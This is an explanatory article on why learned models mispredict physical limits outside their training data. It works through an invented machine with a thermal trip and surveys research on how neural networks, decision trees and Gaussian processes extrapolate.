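# How learned models fail at physical limits outside their training data

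## What does it mean for a model to meet a limit it was never shown?

A learned model is a mathematical function that a computer fits to recorded examples. To predict how much a machine will produce, engineers can derive the answer from the physics of its parts, or they can fit a model to a few months of logs of its settings and output. Fitting a model is often quicker, and it can be very accurate for conditions like those in the logs. But machines have physical limits, values of some quantity such as temperature beyond which they stop, break or behave differently. Operators mostly keep machines well away from these limits, so a model fitted to their logs makes predictions as if the limits did not exist.

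Developers often assume that the data used to train a model, the data used to test it and the data it receives in use all follow the same distribution. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, call this the closed-world assumption and list ordinary ways it can fail, such as a camera mounting coming loose, fog thicker than anyone planned for, or an American car being imported to Britain.

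### An invented machine

The worked example from here on is an invented machine with invented numbers, simple enough to check by hand. Its speed *s* is a percentage of its rated speed, and at speed *s* it turns out 2*s* units an hour. Its logs cover speeds from 40 to 60, evenly spread, all in a 25 °C room with a clean air filter. Running produces heat. At a constant speed the machine warms until it loses heat as fast as it makes it, and the temperature at which it then settles, its steady-state temperature, is

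T = 25 + 0.012 *s*² (in °C).

After a change of speed, the machine's temperature moves gradually to its new steady value, with a thermal time constant of 30 minutes. It completes about 63% of the change in half an hour and about 86% in an hour. At 100 °C, a protective trip shuts the machine down automatically.

A model trained on these logs to predict output from speed will learn the rule "output = 2*s*", which is exactly right within the logs. At speed 90, the model predicts 180 units an hour. But the temperature formula gives 122.2 °C at that speed, so the machine cannot sustain it. The fastest speed it can hold indefinitely is about 79, where T equals 100. In a 40 °C room, the limit drops to about 71 because the same heating starts from a higher temperature. A clogged filter that increases heat build-up by 80% raises the coefficient from 0.012 to 0.0216, which lowers the limit in the cooler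 room to about 59.

| Speed | Room | Filter | Would settle at | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 25 °C | clean | 44.2 °C | keeps running |
| 60 | 25 °C | clean | 68.2 °C | keeps running |
| 60 | 40 °C | clean | 83.2 °C | keeps running |
| 60 | 25 °C | clogged | 102.8 °C | trips |
| 90 | 25 °C | clean | 122.2 °C | trips |

At speed 90 the trip comes late. Suppose the machine has settled at 68.2 °C at speed 60 and the operator turns it up to 90. After *t* minutes its temperature is

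T(*t*) = 122.2 − 54 e^(−*t*/30),

where 54 is the gap between the old steady temperature and the new one. Ten minutes in, the thermometer reads 83.5 °C and units are coming off at the predicted rate of 180 an hour. An operator who stops the trial there will conclude that speed 90 is fine. The machine trips after about 27 minutes, having made some 80 units. If nobody restarts it, that is the whole hour's production, against the 120 units it would have made at speed 60.

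### Inside and outside the data

The training range, which statisticians call the support, is the set of conditions that a model's training data cover. For the invented machine, whose only input is speed, it runs from 40 to 60. *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (Ord, 2024) describes interpolation as finding what lies between the known examples and extrapolation as finding what lies beyond them. Predicting for speed 47.3 is interpolation, even if no log entry has exactly that speed, because entries lie on both sides of it. Predicting for speed 90 is extrapolation because every entry is at 60 or below.

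The edge of the training data is harder to define when a model has several inputs. In *On Extrapolating Past the Range of Observed Data*, written for ecologists who predict animal numbers in places nobody has surveyed, Conn, Johnson and Boveng (2015) note that the textbook warning against extrapolation is clear for one variable but vague for more. A common answer is to use the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that encloses every data point (for two inputs, a rubber band stretched around pins on a board). A cruder test checks whether any input is above its highest recorded value or below its lowest, which amounts to drawing a box around the data. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) used the box in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* because computing hulls for weather data takes too much processing. Any point outside the box is also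 outside the hull, but a point inside the box can be outside the hull too, because a corner of the box may contain no data. For example, a place may have hot days and windy days but never a day that is both.

The hull is much less informative for models with very many inputs, because new points usually fall outside it. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) cites a theorem about points drawn evenly from a ball in *d* dimensions. When *d* is large, a new point almost surely falls outside the hull of the earlier ones unless there are more than about 2^(*d*/2)/*d* of them, which is about eleven trillion examples for 100 inputs. The paper also tests images of handwritten digits. When each image was reduced to ten numbers, 83% of the test images lay inside the hull of the training images, but with twenty numbers only 12% did, and with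 thirty none did. Image classifiers still do well on such test images, so lying outside the hull cannot by itself mean that a model will fail.

That is a fair warning against treating the edge of the hull as the point where predictions generally become unreliable, though it matters less for a machine with only a few settings. In one simulated survey with few variables, Conn and colleagues found that a model overestimated the animal population by 57% across the whole area, but by 16% inside their generalised version of the hull. They chose that run to illustrate the problem, so the gap may not be typical.

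Even for the invented machine, distance from the data is only part of the problem. The rule correctly predicts 140 units an hour when extrapolated to speed 70, and it stays correct up to speed 79. At that point the machine undergoes a regime change, a switch in the relationship between inputs and outputs at a physical limit, and the output it can sustain falls from 158 units an hour to zero.

"Out-of-distribution" is a looser term than "extrapolation". *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis on how models can represent epistemic uncertainty, notes that some researchers use it only for wholly new categories, while others include familiar things in a new style or setting. The broad sense suits machines better. In that sense, an input or situation is out-of-distribution if the process behind the training data would never or almost never produce it. For the invented machine, that process includes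 a clean filter, a 25 °C room and an operator who keeps the speed between 40 and 60. Speed 50 with a clogged filter is therefore out-of-distribution, even though 50 is in the middle of the logged speeds.

### Three ways to arrive at the limit

The simplest way is for an input to leave its range in the training data, as speed 90 does. A program can catch this by comparing the input with the minimum and maximum of that range. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) uses the term diversity shift for test data from a region missing from the training data, when the process generating the data hasn't changed. Speed 90 fits this description well, because the machine's physics is the same at 90 as at 60, including the trip at 100 °C, but the logs don't cover the speeds where the trip matters.

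An unseen limit is harder to notice when each input is within its logged range but the combination is new. Suppose the owner adds some ten-minute bursts at speed 90 to the logs. Speed 90 is now in range, and so is a running time of several hours, because of the long shifts at speed 60. Forty minutes at speed 90 is within both ranges but trips the machine. Room temperature can create the same problem. Logs that covered speed 75 in a 25 °C room (92.5 °C) and speed 60 in a 40 °C room (83.2 °C) would contain no trips, yet speed 75 in the 40 °C room would settle at 107.5 °C.

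Adding variables to a model can only enlarge the area where it must extrapolate. *Assessing cetacean surveys throughout the Mediterranean Sea* compared the waters surveyed for whales and dolphins with the whole sea. It found that more of the sea required extrapolation when sea temperature, plant productivity and eddy energy were combined than when any one of them was used alone. The area can still be small with several variables, since a model using four fixed features of the sea required extrapolation in only 3.7% of the Mediterranean. Values inside a wide gap between observations may also be as poorly supported as values beyond the ends of the data, as Conn and colleagues show for a model that fits a curve instead of a straight line.

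Duration matters because heat accumulates, as it does in laser processing. *Model predictive control for laser thermal processing* (2026) describes a surrogate, a fast learned model used in place of a heat simulation, that was trained on smooth laser paths. On a path with a sharp corner, the laser turned back into material it had just heated, and heat built up beyond anything in the training data. The surrogate mispredicted the temperature there, and the process broke the limit that the controller was supposed to enforce.

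The third way involves a hidden variable, a quantity that affects the outcome but is not among the model's inputs, such as how clogged the filter is. With the filter clogged, the machine at speed 60 heats toward 102.8 °C and trips. The model, whose only input is speed, still predicts 120 units an hour, and a check on speed will not catch the error because 60 is an ordinary value.

This problem is old in machine learning. Widmer and Kubat, in *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts*, recall a program that learned to shift work from overloaded computers in a cluster to idle ones. It could read only the lengths of the processor and disk queues. Whether a given queue meant overload depended on the kind of jobs running, which no variable recorded. In the notation of the review *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), P(X), the distribution of inputs, stays the same while P(y|X),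 the distribution of outcomes for given inputs, changes.

A line of algebra shows how that can happen when the physics has not changed at all. Write U for the hidden variable. What a model learns from the logs is an average over its values:

P(Y | X) = Σ P(Y | X, U) P(U | X), summed over the values of U.

The first factor under the sum is how the machine behaves at a known speed with a known filter, and it is stable. The second is how often the filter was in each state while the logs were collected. In the invented logs, the filter was always clean. Once it clogs, the rule "output = 2*s*" still holds at lower speeds but fails above about 59, where the machine can no longer keep running, and the logs contain no data that could correct the rule. Ord uses a separate term, hyperpolation, for prediction in a direction in which the data never varied. He argues that such predictions can sometimes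 succeed, when a simple larger pattern would explain the slice we can see, but infinitely many patterns fit any slice.

The error can be worse if the hidden variable also influences the inputs, because the model may then learn a relationship in the wrong direction. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2025) gives a synthetic example in which the outcome rises with the input in every environment, but a linear model fitted to the pooled data learns that it falls. The same could happen with the invented machine if its operators slowed it to 40 whenever the filter clogged. The logs would then show 59.6 °C at speed 40 with a clogged filter and 55 °C at speed 50 with a clean one, and a model predicting temperature from speed could learn that slowing the machine heats it.

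### What an engineer would ask

If someone wants to run this machine at speed 90, an engineer will ask about things the logs don't record. What gets hot, and what temperature triggers a shutoff? What is the longest anyone has run it above 60? Ninety is below the rated speed, but is that rating for continuous running or short bursts, and at what room temperature? Who cleans the filter? Has the machine ever tripped, and if so, what happened to those log entries?

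A temperature column would not be enough to find the limit, because its highest steady reading would be 68.2 °C and the number 100 would appear nowhere in it. The engineer knows from outside the data that this kind of heating grows with the square of the speed and that the trip is set at 100 °C. With that knowledge, the engineer can calculate the limit of 79 from the steady temperatures at speeds 40 and 60.

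*Constructing training set using distance between learnt graphical models* describes a close parallel in medicine. Its team wanted to score a transplant patient's risk of a complication called VOD. The patient had already had a thromboembolism, a blood clot that blocks a vessel, but none of the earlier patients in the data had, so the data could not show how it affected the risk. The specialists on the team believed, with moderate confidence, that it raised the risk, so the team put that belief into the model as a starting assumption.

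### Why the test score looks fine

The standard way to check a learned model is to hold back part of the data, say one log entry in five, fit the model to the rest, and score its predictions on the entries held back. For the invented machine, the score will be perfect but will give no information about whether the model's predictions are right at speed 90.

Suppose one model predicts 2*s* at every speed *s*, and another predicts 2*s* up to speed 79 and zero above it. Their predictions are identical at the logged speeds, which run from 40 to 60, so no score computed from the logs can distinguish them, whatever the formula or the number of entries. At speed 90, the first predicts 180 units an hour and the second predicts none. Which of the two a trained model will resemble outside the logged range depends on the type of model and its built-in assumptions.

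Researchers can make the test harder by choosing which data to hold back. Dimitriadis and colleagues removed whole connected regions from 40 datasets, trained models on the remaining data and tested them on the removed regions. Their own model, which adds together smooth curves, lost less accuracy on those regions than LightGBM, a widely used method based on decision trees that is among the best on ordinary tests. So a harder split can reveal differences between models that a random split misses. But it would not help the owner of the invented machine. If the owner trained a model on speeds 40 to 55 and tested it on 55 to 60, the rule "output = 2*s*" would pass again, because it holds in that range. The owner would then have more confidence in the rule at speed 90, without good reason.

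Even when a test includes the dangerous conditions, an average score can hide the errors made in them. On the laser's cornered path, the typical error over the whole run was 17.2 K. *Model predictive control for laser thermal processing* says this figure understates the problem, because the error that broke the limit was concentrated at the corner. Zhang and colleagues found the same effect in global weather forecasts. Most of the AI models they examined beat the leading physics-based model on temperature when scored on all of 2020, but all of them did worse than it at nearly every forecast length when scored only on record-breaking events. They could run that second test because 2020 had 162,751 heat records to score against. The owner of the invented machine can't run a similar test, having no entries from above speed 60 and none that end in a trip.

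## What does a learned model predict outside its training range?

*Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) points out that infinitely many rules fit any finite set of data and disagree outside it. A model's prediction for the invented machine at speed 90 therefore depends on how the model is built. The table compares the main families, using speed to predict output with one model and steady-state temperature with another.

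| Model | Beyond the data | Output at speed 90 | Temperature at speed 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU network | continues in a straight line | about 180 | about 111 °C |
| Tanh or sigmoid network | flattens to a constant | depends on its weights | depends on its weights |
| Decision tree | repeats its outermost value | just under 120 | just under 68 °C |
| Gaussian process, common settings | returns to its prior mean | about 100 | about 55 °C |
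| The machine itself | trips at 100 °C | 0 after the trip | 122.2 °C if nothing stopped it |

### Straight lines

A neural network passes its inputs through layers of simple units. A ReLU unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. If speed is the only input, the network's prediction is a series of connected straight segments, and training moves the bends between them to reduce the error on the data. No data beyond the training range influences the bends, so the last segment usually continues past the edge of that range.

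Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved a precise version of this. Start at the origin, where every input is zero, and move away in a fixed direction **v** to the point *t***v**. For a further step *h* in the same direction, the prediction *f* satisfies

f(*t***v** + *h***v**) − f(*t***v**) → β*h* as *t* → ∞,

where β is a constant slope that depends on the direction and the training data. The difference between the actual slope and β shrinks at a rate of 1/*t*. The proof covers two-layer networks trained with squared error in the "neural tangent kernel regime". This is an idealisation in which the network is infinitely wide and gradient descent, the usual training procedure, takes infinitely small steps.

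Real networks are finite, so the team also trained ordinary ones of various depths and widths. Outside the training data, their predictions followed nearly straight lines (R² above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit), often starting close to the edge of the data. The networks therefore missed curved targets such as squares, square roots and cosines.

These networks extrapolate correctly when the true relationship is linear and the training data include points in every direction from the origin. Xu and colleagues proved that, under these conditions and in the same idealised regime, the network converges to the true function everywhere as the number of training examples grows. In their experiments, errors were much larger when one input was constant or some inputs were always positive. Room temperature in the machine's logs would be a constant input, because every row would record 25 °C.

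The logged speeds, 40 to 60, are all on one side of zero, but engineers commonly subtract the average from each variable before training. Speed then runs from −10 to 10, the shifted output is still twice the shifted speed, and the network predicts about 180 units an hour at an actual speed of 90. The theorem also requires the relationship to stay linear outside the logged range.

The temperature model is wrong even without a trip, because temperature rises with the square of the speed. A line that continues the curve's slope at speed 60 rises 1.44 °C for each extra point of speed and reaches 111.4 °C at speed 90, nearly 11 degrees too low. An engineer who knew about the 100 °C trip and relied on this line would set the fastest safe speed at 82 instead of 79. At speed 81, the line predicts 98.4 °C, but the machine would trip at 100 °C on its way to 103.7 °C.

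*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, September 2026) describes the same behaviour geometrically. A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into regions and applies one linear formula in each. The outermost regions have no outer boundary because no data lie further out to create one, so the formula from the edge of the data applies at any distance. Rocha and colleagues credit this observation to earlier work. They propose that a model extrapolates exactly only if it computes a function with the same structure as the process behind the data.

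A network extrapolates correctly only if it can represent the true relationship and the training data determine which of the functions it can represent is the right one. A ReLU network trained on an interval around zero can learn |*x*|, whose graph is two straight lines that meet at a point, and extrapolate it with almost no error. It can also represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but if it is trained on only three of them, it will not reproduce the other forty-seven.

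The machine's trip is like one of those missing teeth. Its sustained output rises in a straight line up to speed 79 and is zero after that. A ReLU network can approximate this arbitrarily closely by joining the two pieces with a very steep segment, but the network fails here because the logs contain no drop. Rocha and colleagues mainly emphasize representation, arguing that few real mechanisms consist of straight pieces. That explains the temperature error well, but not the output error.

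Many current networks use smoother units. GELU, a common choice in the transformers behind language models, is close to zero for large negative inputs and close to a straight line for large positive ones. Rocha and colleagues trained a GELU network with 64 units on *y* = *x*² between −3 and 3. Its output grew without limit on both sides, because 34 of the units rose to the right and 30 to the left. At *x* = 200 it gave about 1,100, where the true value is 40,000. Between 3 and 6, it followed the curve better than their ReLU and sigmoid networks did, so the eventual straight line is a poor guide to the error just outside the data.

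Knowing a network's family does not tell you exactly what it will predict. Müller, Hollmann and Hutter (2024), in *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations*, trained 100 small ReLU networks to classify two inputs, 0 and 1, changing only the random seed. All of them classified 0 and 1 correctly, but they disagreed about the values in between, where they had no training data. Adding a little random noise to the training inputs made their predictions much more consistent. Some uncertainty estimates rely on this kind of disagreement between networks.

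### Plateaus

A tanh unit's output stays between −1 and 1, and a sigmoid unit's stays between 0 and 1. As speed increases, the weighted sum inside each first-layer unit keeps rising or keeps falling, so the unit's output settles at one of its two limits. Each later layer then receives nearly constant inputs, so the prediction also becomes nearly constant.

Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025), in *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*, prove this for networks with one input and one output. If the training data lie between *a* and *b*, there is a constant *c* such that

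|f(*x*) − *c*| ≤ C e^(−κ(*x* − *b*)) as *x* → +∞,

and a similar bound holds in the other direction. C and κ are positive numbers that depend on the trained weights.

Their informal statement of the result, that the network converges to a constant "as it approaches the border of the training domain", is stronger than what they prove. If C is large or κ is small, the prediction can keep rising well past the border. Rocha and colleagues measured a case of this with a sigmoid network trained on *x*² between −3 and 3. The curve's value is 9 at both borders, but the network levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. For the invented machine, a sigmoid network might predict 125 units an hour at speed 90, or 160, and the theorem does not determine which without the trained weights.

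Predictions that flatten outside the training range can be more accurate than ones that continue in a straight line if the real quantity also levels off. *A Critical Assessment of PINNs and Operator Learning for Geotechnical Engineering* (2025) gives an example from soil consolidation, the slow settling of ground under load. Three networks were trained on the first two years of data, and all fitted it to within about 2 to 3 mm. For year ten, the ReLU network predicted about 290 mm of settlement, 190 mm too much. Its typical error from year two to year ten was 104 mm, compared with 32 mm for the tanh and sigmoid networks, which levelled off too early.

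Networks extrapolate better when their units resemble the target function. Xu and colleagues found that tanh networks could extrapolate a tanh curve if the training range was wide enough. Two-layer networks with squaring units could extrapolate a quadratic, but four-layer ones could not, because the extra layers produce higher powers. A two-layer squaring network would suit the machine's temperature curve, but the person choosing it would already need to know that heating grows with the square of the speed. Choosing the network on that basis is a way of building physics into the model.

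Dakhmouche and Gorji tried a more general fix, adding together sigmoid networks of different depths. This reduced the average squared error outside the training range from 1.172 to 0.082 on a sine wave, but increased it from 0.0018 to 0.0076 on a tanh curve, to which an ordinary sigmoid network is already well suited.

### Trees and Gaussian processes

A decision tree sorts its inputs with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the speed is above 59, and predicts the average outcome of the training examples in the same group. The answers for a speed of 90 are the same as for a speed of 60, so both fall into the top group. If that group covers training speeds from 59 to 60, the prediction for both is 119 units an hour. LightGBM and similar methods add up the predictions of many trees, but once the speed is above every threshold in those trees, the total is constant too.

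The post *Why Don't Machine Learning Models Extrapolate?* shows this with models trained to predict molecular weight from chemical structure. The training set had 750 molecules with weights under 400, and the test set had 250 with weights between 500 and 800. LightGBM's predictions had no correlation with the true weights, and all but a few, which were slightly above 400, stayed within the training range. Linear regression on the same descriptors extended to the heavier molecules. A neural network designed for molecules stayed within the training range, as LightGBM did, so we can't assume that every network design extrapolates in a straight line like plain ReLU networks.

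A Gaussian process starts from a default value, the prior mean, and adjusts it according to nearby data. Its prediction has the form

f(*x*) = *m* + Σ *wᵢ* k(*x*, *xᵢ*), summed over the training points *xᵢ*,

where *m* is the prior mean, the *wᵢ* are weights calculated from the data, and k measures how closely the outcomes at two inputs should be related. A common choice is k = e^(−*d*²/2ℓ²), where *d* is the distance between the inputs and ℓ is a length scale. Suppose ℓ is 5 points of speed. Between speeds 60 and 90, k is then about 0.000000015, so the data hardly affect the prediction and it falls back to *m*. Users often set *m* to the average of the training outcomes, which for the machine is 100 units an hour.

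The prediction depends on the kernel k and its length scale ℓ. With ℓ at 30, k between those speeds is 0.61, so the data still have a strong influence. A kernel with a linear term can continue the line to 180. Smooth kernels have trouble with a sudden drop even where data exist. Müller and colleagues found that a Gaussian process modelling a step function got worse as they added correct data.

### Drift towards the average

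Deep networks have no explicit prior mean, but many behave as if they did. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that predictions often move towards a single value as inputs become less like the training data. That value is usually close to the best constant guess, which would minimise the average training error if the network ignored its input. With squared error, the best constant guess is the average outcome, so for the machine it would again be 100. For a classifier, it is the share of each class in the training data.

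They tested this on seven image datasets (CIFAR10, ImageNet, OfficeHome, two collections called BREEDS, one of skin lesions, and one of faces labelled with ages) and a set of Amazon reviews. The unfamiliar inputs included blurred and corrupted pictures, sketches of objects the network had seen only in photographs, skin images from other countries, and reviews by different users. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a separate, simple model to tell it apart from the training data. The more easily that model could do so, the closer the network's predictions generally came to the best constant.

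Kang and colleagues' explanation is that each layer's weights are tuned to patterns in the training data. Unfamiliar inputs match those patterns less well, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer until the constants added along the way dominate the result. In the trained networks they examined, the constants alone produced an output close to the best single prediction for all inputs.

There were exceptions to this drift towards the constant. When the team deliberately altered handwritten digits to fool a classifier, its predictions moved further from the constant. Predictions from a network that estimated age from faces drifted towards the constant on blurred pictures, but rose on pictures with speckled "impulse" noise. The team suspects that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

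Rocha and colleagues explain why these networks drift, rather than follow a straight line without limit, by citing the large number of inputs and features such as normalisation layers, which keep a network's outputs or internal signals bounded. Normalisation can't be the whole explanation, since Kang and colleagues saw similar shrinking with and without it, and some of their networks predicted quantities with no upper bound. How the input differs from the training data may matter more. If a ReLU network has no added constants, doubling every input doubles the output, so a larger value of a familiar input makes the signal grow. The signal shrinks for a sketch, whose pixels stay within the usual limits but form an unfamiliar pattern. Speed 90 is a larger value of a familiar input, so a plain ReLU network whose only input is speed should follow the line to 180. A network that takes camera images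 of the machine might well drift to 100.

Kang and colleagues also used this drift to make a network more cautious. They trained it to predict the reward for each possible response to a picture: 1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for naming any given class is −3.5, so the network declines more often as its predictions drift towards the averages. This worked because they had set the rewards so that the average favoured caution, which an average of 100 units an hour does not.

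Rocha and colleagues consider a prediction that drifts towards the average in some ways more dangerous than one that continues along a straight line, because a mid-range value arouses less suspicion. For the invented machine, though, the straight-line prediction seems less likely to arouse suspicion. An operator who gets 120 at speed 60 would expect 180 at speed 90, so a prediction of 100 would look odd.

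### Is prediction in high dimensions always extrapolation?

Balestriero and colleagues conclude from their convex-hull results that practically every prediction is extrapolation when a model has more than about 100 inputs, and that extrapolation is therefore not necessarily something to avoid. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already used the same definition of extrapolation and explained that the effect occurs because most of a shape's volume lies near its boundary in high dimensions.

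The main objection is that the hull is the wrong way to define the range. Images contain thousands of pixel values but may vary in far fewer ways. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, gives a small example with two neurons that each respond most strongly to a different position along a line. Every position between two training positions is inside the range on the line, but the line becomes a curve when the two neurons' responses are plotted against each other, so all of those positions lie outside the hull.

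Balestriero and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They repeated the hull test on 30 randomly chosen internal signals of a trained image network and found only 14% of test digits and 1% of ImageNet test pictures inside the hull. They also warned that compressing data can make points outside the hull appear to be inside it. They showed this with the corners of a high-dimensional cube. No corner lies in the hull of the others, but common methods for drawing data in two dimensions placed some corners in the middle of the rest.

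Bonnasse-Gahot compressed the 128 signals in a network's last hidden layer to a few numbers, then rebuilt the signals from those numbers to check whether the network could still classify images. Eight numbers, and sometimes four, were enough to keep its accuracy, and most test images lay inside the hull of the training images in this smaller space. The compressed numbers therefore keep what the classifier needs, but compression may have moved some points inside the hull, so the cube example still partly applies.

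Bonnasse-Gahot also found that closeness to the training examples predicted accuracy better than being inside the hull did. *Over-parameterization* (2022) is consistent with this finding. It reports that all test images fall outside the training hull but calls the extent of the extrapolation "significant yet limited". A test image can be outside the hull and still be close to many training images.

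None of this makes the prediction for speed 90 reliable, since that speed is beyond the logged range by one and a half times the range's width. But distance from the logged range doesn't show at what speed the machine will trip, either. Speeds 78 and 80 are almost equally far from the logged range, yet the machine would settle at 98.0 °C at speed 78 and heat up toward 101.8 °C at speed 80.

### Borrowing a difference from the data

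Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Extrapolate*, propose a way to reach some points outside the range. Instead of predicting from an input *x* directly, their "transductive" model compares it with a training example *x*′, called the anchor, and predicts from the anchor and the difference between them:

f(*x*) = ⟨u(*x* − *x*′), v(*x*′)⟩.

Here u and v are learned functions that each produce a list of numbers, and the brackets mean multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the results. The model trains on pairs of examples. For a new input outside the training range, it picks an anchor whose difference from the input resembles one that occurred in training, so only the combination of anchor and difference is new.

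For the machine, a training pair might be speeds 40 and 60, with logged outputs of 80 and 120. To predict the output at speed 80, the model can take speed 60 as the anchor and apply the same difference of 20. If that step always adds the same amount of output, speed 80 should give 160.

This works only if the training pairs cover enough combinations of anchors and differences, and the true relationship has the form of the equation above, with short lists. The relationship can be written as a table with a row for every difference and a column for every anchor. If a few patterns generate the table, the filled-in part can determine a missing corner. Netanyahu and colleagues prove a bound on the error in that corner, provided the filled-in part reveals all of the patterns and the training error is small enough.

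The method extrapolated accurately on periodic functions, where standard networks failed, but was much less effective on a polynomial. In a simulation where a robot had to strike a ball so that it rolled to a target, the method was trained on ball masses from 60 to 130 and tested on masses from 5 to 15. Its average error was 0.149, compared with 0.469 for an ordinary network and 0.105 for the expert demonstrations. On an easier reaching task, a simple linear model did just as well as the method.

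The relational approach can extrapolate only a limited distance, because it relies on differences between inputs that resemble differences in the training data. In tests on simple functions, predictions held up for about one width of the training range beyond its edge. *Learning to Extrapolate to New Tasks* (2026), which applies the approach to whole tasks, illustrates it with projectiles launched at speeds of 30 to 60 in training and 65 in the test. The test speed is 5 above a training range 30 wide, well within that distance.

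For the invented machine, the largest difference between logged speeds is 20, so the method can reach speed 80 at most. Speed 90 is out of reach because it is 30 away from the nearest possible anchor. Even at 80, the prediction of 160 units an hour is wrong, because the machine trips just above 79. The structural assumption holds perfectly in the logs but fails when the machine trips.

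## Why is the limit missing from the data, and would more data help?

The invented machine's logs would look the same if it had no limit at all. Imagine two possible worlds, one without the trip and one with it. A learning method receives identical logs in both, so it will give the same prediction for speed 90. Call that prediction *a*. The true answers are 180 and 0, and

|180 − *a*| + |*a* − 0| ≥ 180,

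so in at least one world the prediction is wrong by 90 units an hour or more. This holds for any type of model and any number of log entries. If the method involves chance, as neural network training usually does, the same inequality applies to its average errors.

### When more of the same data helps

The two worlds above agree exactly within the logs. More often, two explanations differ slightly within the training range and a great deal outside it. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* gives a limit on how well anyone can tell them apart. Let ε be the typical (root-mean-square) difference between them within the range, *n* the number of log entries and σ the size of the random error in each. For any procedure that picks one of the two from the logs, the chance of picking correctly, in whichever world it does worse, is at most

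Φ(√*n* ε / 2σ),

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. If ε is zero, as it is for the worlds with and without a trip, the limit is one half for every *n*, no better than a coin toss.

For the machine's temperature, ε is not zero. Suppose the owner logs steady temperatures with a thermometer whose random error is 1 °C. Between speeds 40 and 60, the true curve differs from the best straight line by about 0.36 °C. At speed 90, the line predicts 103 °C, but the true temperature is 122 °C. With ten readings from the lower range, the chance of telling the line from the curve is at most 71%. With a hundred, it can reach 96%, so more readings from the same range are useful here.

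They also make the forecast more precise. A quadratic fitted to a hundred evenly spread readings forecasts about 122 °C at speed 90, with a standard error of about 5 °C. An engineer who knows that the heating depends only on the square of the speed can leave out the linear term, which cuts the standard error to about 1 °C. Without that knowledge, the owner would need about 3,000 readings for the same precision.

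But a forecast of 122 °C is not enough to predict a shutdown, because the trip setting is still missing from the logs. The logs would look the same if the setting were 130 °C instead of 100 °C, but the machine would then run at speed 90 without stopping. With a thermometer, the unknown limit is a temperature instead of a speed, which may be easier to look up. A single logged trip could also supply it, if the log recorded the temperature at the moment of shutdown.

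### What the data leave open

The paper's main experiment compares a sine wave with a ninth-degree polynomial that stays within about 1% of it between −π and π. Beyond π, the wave turns back while the polynomial rises steeply. An ordinary network trained on the sine had an error of 0.3% inside the training range and 156% between π and 3π. The same network, given sin *x* and cos *x* as inputs instead of *x*, had an error of 0.3% in both ranges. But if the true function had been the polynomial, the second network's error beyond π would have been 99.8%. When SINDy, a method that searches for a formula with few terms, worked directly on *x*, it continued the polynomial perfectly but missed the sine by more than 9,999%.

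The experiment used data without noise, so the two curves were distinguishable in principle and the Φ formula set no useful limit. Given four candidate descriptions, cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the training data, still chose a polynomial instead of the correct sine-based description in 19% of 300 trials. Validation on data from just beyond the training range chose correctly every time.

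Data from just past the boundary can therefore help much more than extra data from inside it. But the paper's guarantee for this method assumes that the candidates begin to differ at the boundary. The worlds with and without a trip are identical up to speed 79, so readings at speeds 60 to 65 would leave the owner just as uncertain about the trip.

Data from other systems may help if the new system resembles them. TimesFM, a forecasting model pretrained on a large collection of time series, continued the sine wave with an error of 8.9%. It also forecast something close to a sine wave when given the polynomial, with an error of 99.8%.

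The same paper also reports a test on real planets. Models were trained to predict orbital periods using data on 1,881 planets that orbit within half the Earth–Sun distance of their stars, then tested on 481 planets further out. A network using distance and stellar mass was wrong by 79%. Kepler's third law is linear when written in logarithms, and linear regression on the logarithms of the same two quantities was wrong by 3.8%. The network was still wrong by 61% when given the logarithms, so the model also had to extrapolate in a straight line.

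### Limits that leave a trace

Some systems do show signs of a coming change. Patel and Ott (2022), in *Using Machine Learning to Anticipate Tipping Points and Extrapolate to Post-Tipping Dynamics*, studied tipping points, at which a slowly drifting system abruptly changes its behaviour. Their main example was the Lorenz system, three equations that describe a simplified convecting fluid. In the first test, its motion repeats a regular cycle until a parameter ρ reaches about 166, then becomes chaotic and covers a much wider range of values. They let the parameter drift according to

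ρ(*t*) = 154 + 8 e^(*t*/100)

and trained a model on data from before *t* = 0, when ρ was at most 162 and the motion was still regular. The model was a reservoir computer, a recurrent network in which training adjusts only the output weights. It received the three variables and a signal that rose steadily with time, but never ρ itself.

Patel and Ott ran the model forward from 1,000 starting points. Its predictions changed from regular to chaotic motion, and the chaotic values had roughly the right distribution. The predicted change came late. At *t* = 60 the real system was already chaotic while the predictions were still regular, but by *t* = 80 both were chaotic. Patel and Ott argue that the model could predict the change because the cycle moved as ρ drifted, so the training data covered a band of motions and contained information about how the motion was changing.

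When ρ drifted by less than 0.1 during training, the model predicted regular motion indefinitely, although the real system became chaotic near *t* = 200. Adding small random disturbances to the system itself solved this, because they pushed it off its cycle during training, so the data showed how it behaved nearby. In another test system, the Ikeda map, the model predicted the later behaviour reliably only when disturbances had already caused occasional extreme values in the training data.

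The validation test also mattered. When Patel and Ott chose the model's settings only for short-term accuracy, the same type of model missed the transition in the first Lorenz test. They also had to check over a long validation period that the model reproduced the system's overall pattern of behaviour.

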